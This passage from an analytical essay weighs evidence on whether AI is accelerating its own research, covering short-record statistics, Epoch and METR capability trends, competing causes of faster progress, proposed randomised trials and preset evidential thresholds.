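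Using several indicators makes the result less dependent on any one misleading trend. The dates are the weak point because they come from extending a slow trend in a straight line, which assumes that nothing will accelerate, and that is what's in dispute. The tests would also detect an AI feedback loop late, since a few companies could speed up their research for years before it changed a country's income statistics. The results are good evidence that the US economy wasn't accelerating by 2015, but we can infer little from them about AI research in 2026.

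### How little a short record can tell us

Researchers who study AI have only a few years of relevant data. Suppose that a technology starts out growing at an instantaneous rate of 50% a year, which would compound to about 65% over a full year if it held steady. After three years, the technology is at 4.5 times its starting level if E = 1 and 5.1 times if E = 1.1. These levels differ by only 13%, even though growth stays steady for ever with E = 1 and the level reaches infinity after 20 years with E = 1.1.

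Even small measurement errors can hide such a difference. Suppose we measure the technology once a year, with a typical error of 10% each time. With E = 1.1, growth on a log scale rises from 51% in the first year to 57% in the third, a difference of 6 percentage points. Measurement errors alone would typically change this difference by about 20 points, three times its real size. By the tenth year growth has reached 95%, and the difference from the first year is 44 points, about twice the typical error in the difference.

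A strong loop is much easier to detect. With E = 1.5, growth rises from 58% in the first year to 139% in the third, and this rise is four times the typical error. A few years of steady growth can therefore rule out a strong loop with fixed outside inputs, but not a weak one.

Longer records don't solve the whole problem. Ord gives the example of a technology that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continues, the technology grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Many modellers would mistake it for a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. E is 3.5 in the second month, 2.1 in the third and less than 1.1 after a year, and it keeps falling towards 1.

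No finite record can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. Ord would still count an E above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and an E below 1 as some evidence against one. He also suggests looking at how E is changing, and how quickly and how far the generation time can fall.

Fast progress is an even poorer guide, because it can happen without a self-amplifying loop, and such a loop can produce slow progress. Burtsev therefore recommends comparing successive development cycles instead of looking at the slope of a benchmark. He measures capability by the lowest cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, with resource prices held constant. Suppose a research budget halves that cost in one cycle. If the same budget cuts it by two thirds in the next cycle, and that cycle takes no longer, the gains are outweighing the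 growing difficulty, but if it cuts the cost by only a third, they aren't.

### AI progress since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the clearest public evidence of a change of pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, finds that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, finds a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress sped up once and has been roughly steady since.

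Comparing individual models can give a different impression, but it is less reliable than fitting lines to all the leading models. The best score rose from 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rate of increase was about 11 points a year between the first two and 16 between the last two, which suggests acceleration. However, an error of one point in GPT-5's score would change the first rate by about 1.5 points a year and the second by about 1 in the opposite direction.

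METR's time horizon also sped up, although the size of the change depends on where we start. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, gives these doubling times for the 50% horizon:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR corrected its method in March, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The last doubling time was therefore probably a little too short. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80% horizon, or about sevenfold growth a year. This longer doubling time isn't evidence of a slowdown, because the two figures measure different horizons.

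We can't learn much about the most recent models from their time horizons, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Suppose that the longest tasks take 16 hours, and that halving a task's length multiplies a model's odds of success by 1.8. A model with a 24-hour horizon would succeed on 59% of the longest tasks, and one with a 48-hour horizon on 72%. If there were ten such tasks, the second model would complete just over one more than the first on average, so a single lucky success could nearly double a model's estimated horizon. METR reported Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours", which is consistent with both continued steady growth and a sharp acceleration.

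The evidence from inside the companies is mixed. Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI and didn't find one. METR's October 2026 assessment found that progress there was about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. The two findings may be compatible, because a recent doubling isn't yet a sustained one and AI could have caused most of the speed-up but not all of it.

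Even if AI alone caused a sustained doubling of the growth rate, that wouldn't show that the loop had crossed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. While outside inputs keep growing, a loop of strength 0.5 is enough to double the growth rate eventually, and the current loop's strength is roughly estimated at 0.56. A twofold speed-up is still a sensible warning sign for a company that worries about the pace of progress.

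Ramez Naam (September 2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, points out that OpenAI's models had made little progress on a test built from the company's real research tasks. This counts against the view that the loop is already strong, because its effects should appear first in research. Scores can stay flat while models improve if the tasks need several abilities and the models still lack one. But a strong loop should have closed such gaps fairly quickly.

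The best reply to Naam is METR's October assessment, which came out a month later and drew on evidence that outsiders don't have. If METR is right, AI was already speeding up research at one leading company while public measures looked steady. But nobody else can check this conclusion because of Anthropic's redactions. The public trends and Naam's evidence count against a loop far above the threshold, but they aren't enough to determine whether it is slightly above or below.

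### Four causes of a faster trend

AI feedback is only one possible reason for the change of pace in 2024. Companies were also spending more on researchers, buying more compute, and adopting a new training method that uses reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through long problems. Each of these causes should affect the data differently, and the differences would be largest if outside inputs stopped growing.

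| Cause | What else we should see | If inputs stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| More spending on researchers | Progress follows hiring, even in teams that hardly use AI | Growth fades as ideas get harder to find |
| More compute | The companies with the most chips gain most | Growth slows soon, especially if the best new algorithms need larger training runs |
| A new training method | A jump at about the same time in every company that adopts it, mainly in the skills it trains | Gains continue until the method has little left to give |
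| AI feedback below the threshold | Teams with better AI make faster progress | Growth fades, but more slowly than it would without AI |
| AI feedback above the threshold | The same, with the loop's measured strength above 1 | The growth rate keeps rising |

The timing suggests that the new method caused the jump in ECI. The jump came at about the time reasoning models appeared, and well before there was clear evidence that AI made researchers more productive. Steady growth in compute is less likely to explain a sudden change. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. But there is little public data on training compute since 2024, so a recent surge could have gone unnoticed.

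The causes can also work together. A new method may need more compute, and sales of the better models may fund it. We therefore shouldn't expect to find a single cause, and it is more useful to ask how much progress would continue if the outside inputs stopped growing.

We can work out how different the answers would be. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that λ and β are both 0.6. Then the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stop growing. Two years later, efficiency would be growing at these rates:

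| Strength of the AI loop | Growth after two years | Compared with the starting rate, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 1.6-fold a year | 43% |
| 0.56 | 2.0-fold a year | 63% |
| 1.1 | 3.5-fold a year | 115% |

These differences are far larger than those in the first example, because growth in outside inputs no longer sustains growth in the weaker loops. No leading company is likely to freeze its budget for two years as a test, but something similar may happen anyway. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If enough projects were cancelled to slow the growth of compute, researchers could see how much algorithmic progress slowed with it. The results would be harder to interpret than those of a planned test, since companies might respond by moving chips from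 serving customers to research.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

Ho and Whitfill's call for experiments makes sense for the same reason, because labour, compute and AI capability have all risen together. In the kind of randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, a company could ask every team to make the same model more efficient in the same number of weeks, but give some teams ten times as much AI labour. It could also vary the teams' compute for experiments, to see whether the extra labour helps more when compute is plentiful.

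The amounts have to differ a lot. Take the earlier formula in which labour and compute matter equally at the start, with λ = 0.6. The table shows how much faster a team with extra labour and the same compute should make progress, depending on σ, the elasticity of substitution:

| Extra labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

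A trial that only doubled the labour would hardly distinguish the three cases, and differences in skill between teams could easily hide the effect. A tenfold increase should give a clear result. Hiring ten times as many people would be extremely expensive, but running ten times as many AI agents is affordable, which is a good reason to vary AI labour first.

Such a trial would measure how well labour can replace compute, but not how much a better model adds to research. To measure that contribution, a company could assign an older and a newer model at random, as METR did in its pilot study, and choose research tasks whose results take longer to check. It would also need to track whether the improvements carry over to the next model, because some gains in the trial would disappear during testing or work only in small training runs.

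Cunningham and colleagues think that estimating the loop's strength, tracking it, and extrapolating when it might cross 1 is arguably the most important empirical work in this area. Repeated estimates are useful even if each one is biased. Suppose staff always claim twice the productivity gain they get. If the true gain rises from 1.5-fold to threefold, they report a rise from threefold to sixfold, which overstates both levels but correctly shows that the gain doubled. This works only if the bias stays the same, so companies should keep asking the same questions and check some of the answers with trials.

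Reports of generation times would add evidence that capability scores don't contain. If successive cycles take 12, 10.8 and 9.7 months, each is 10% shorter than the last, and this could continue for a while. If they take 12, 9 and 9 months, the cycle may have reached its minimum length. Capabilities could still improve very quickly, since each cycle might bring a larger gain. But if the minimum is permanent, Ord's theorem rules out a singularity.

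### Fixing the thresholds in advance

People who expect an explosion and people who doubt it can both interpret almost any new result to fit their view. The best protection is to agree on what would count as evidence before the data arrive. The thresholds below come from the worked examples where possible and otherwise from recent trends. Other values would also be reasonable if researchers chose them beforehand.

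| Observation | Counts for self-sustaining acceleration | Counts for stalling | Counts for neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency after two years with outside inputs held fixed | Above 110% of the starting rate | Below 80% | 80% to 110% |
| Loop strength, estimated every six months by the same method | Whole uncertainty range above 1, three times running | Whole range below 1 and no upward trend, three times running | Range includes 1, or is below 1 and rising |
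| Progress with ten times the AI labour and the same compute, in a randomised trial | More than 2 times as fast | Less than 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 to 2 times as fast |
| ECI trend over two years | Above 21 points a year, with no faster growth in spending or compute | Below 10 points a year, with no slower growth in spending or compute | 10 to 21 points a year, or any change that follows the inputs |
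| Generation time over three cycles | At least 10% shorter each time, with gains per cycle at least as large | At least 10% longer each time, with no larger gains per cycle | Anything else |
| Time horizon above 16 hours on METR's current tasks | Never | Never | Always |
| Share of code that AI writes | Never | Never | Always |

Growth with fixed inputs deserves the most weight because it is the only row that measures self-sustaining acceleration directly. The labour trial tests one condition for that acceleration, but a good result wouldn't be enough to show it, because λ could still be smaller than β. The ECI row is the easiest to check but provides the weakest evidence, since a new training method could push the trend above 21 points a year without any AI feedback.

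Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of the first five rows had a 5% chance of wrongly indicating acceleration, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23%. So researchers should also decide in advance which rows take priority when results conflict. A result that meets the threshold for a year or two could still be a growth spurt, so they need to keep measuring after the first positive result.
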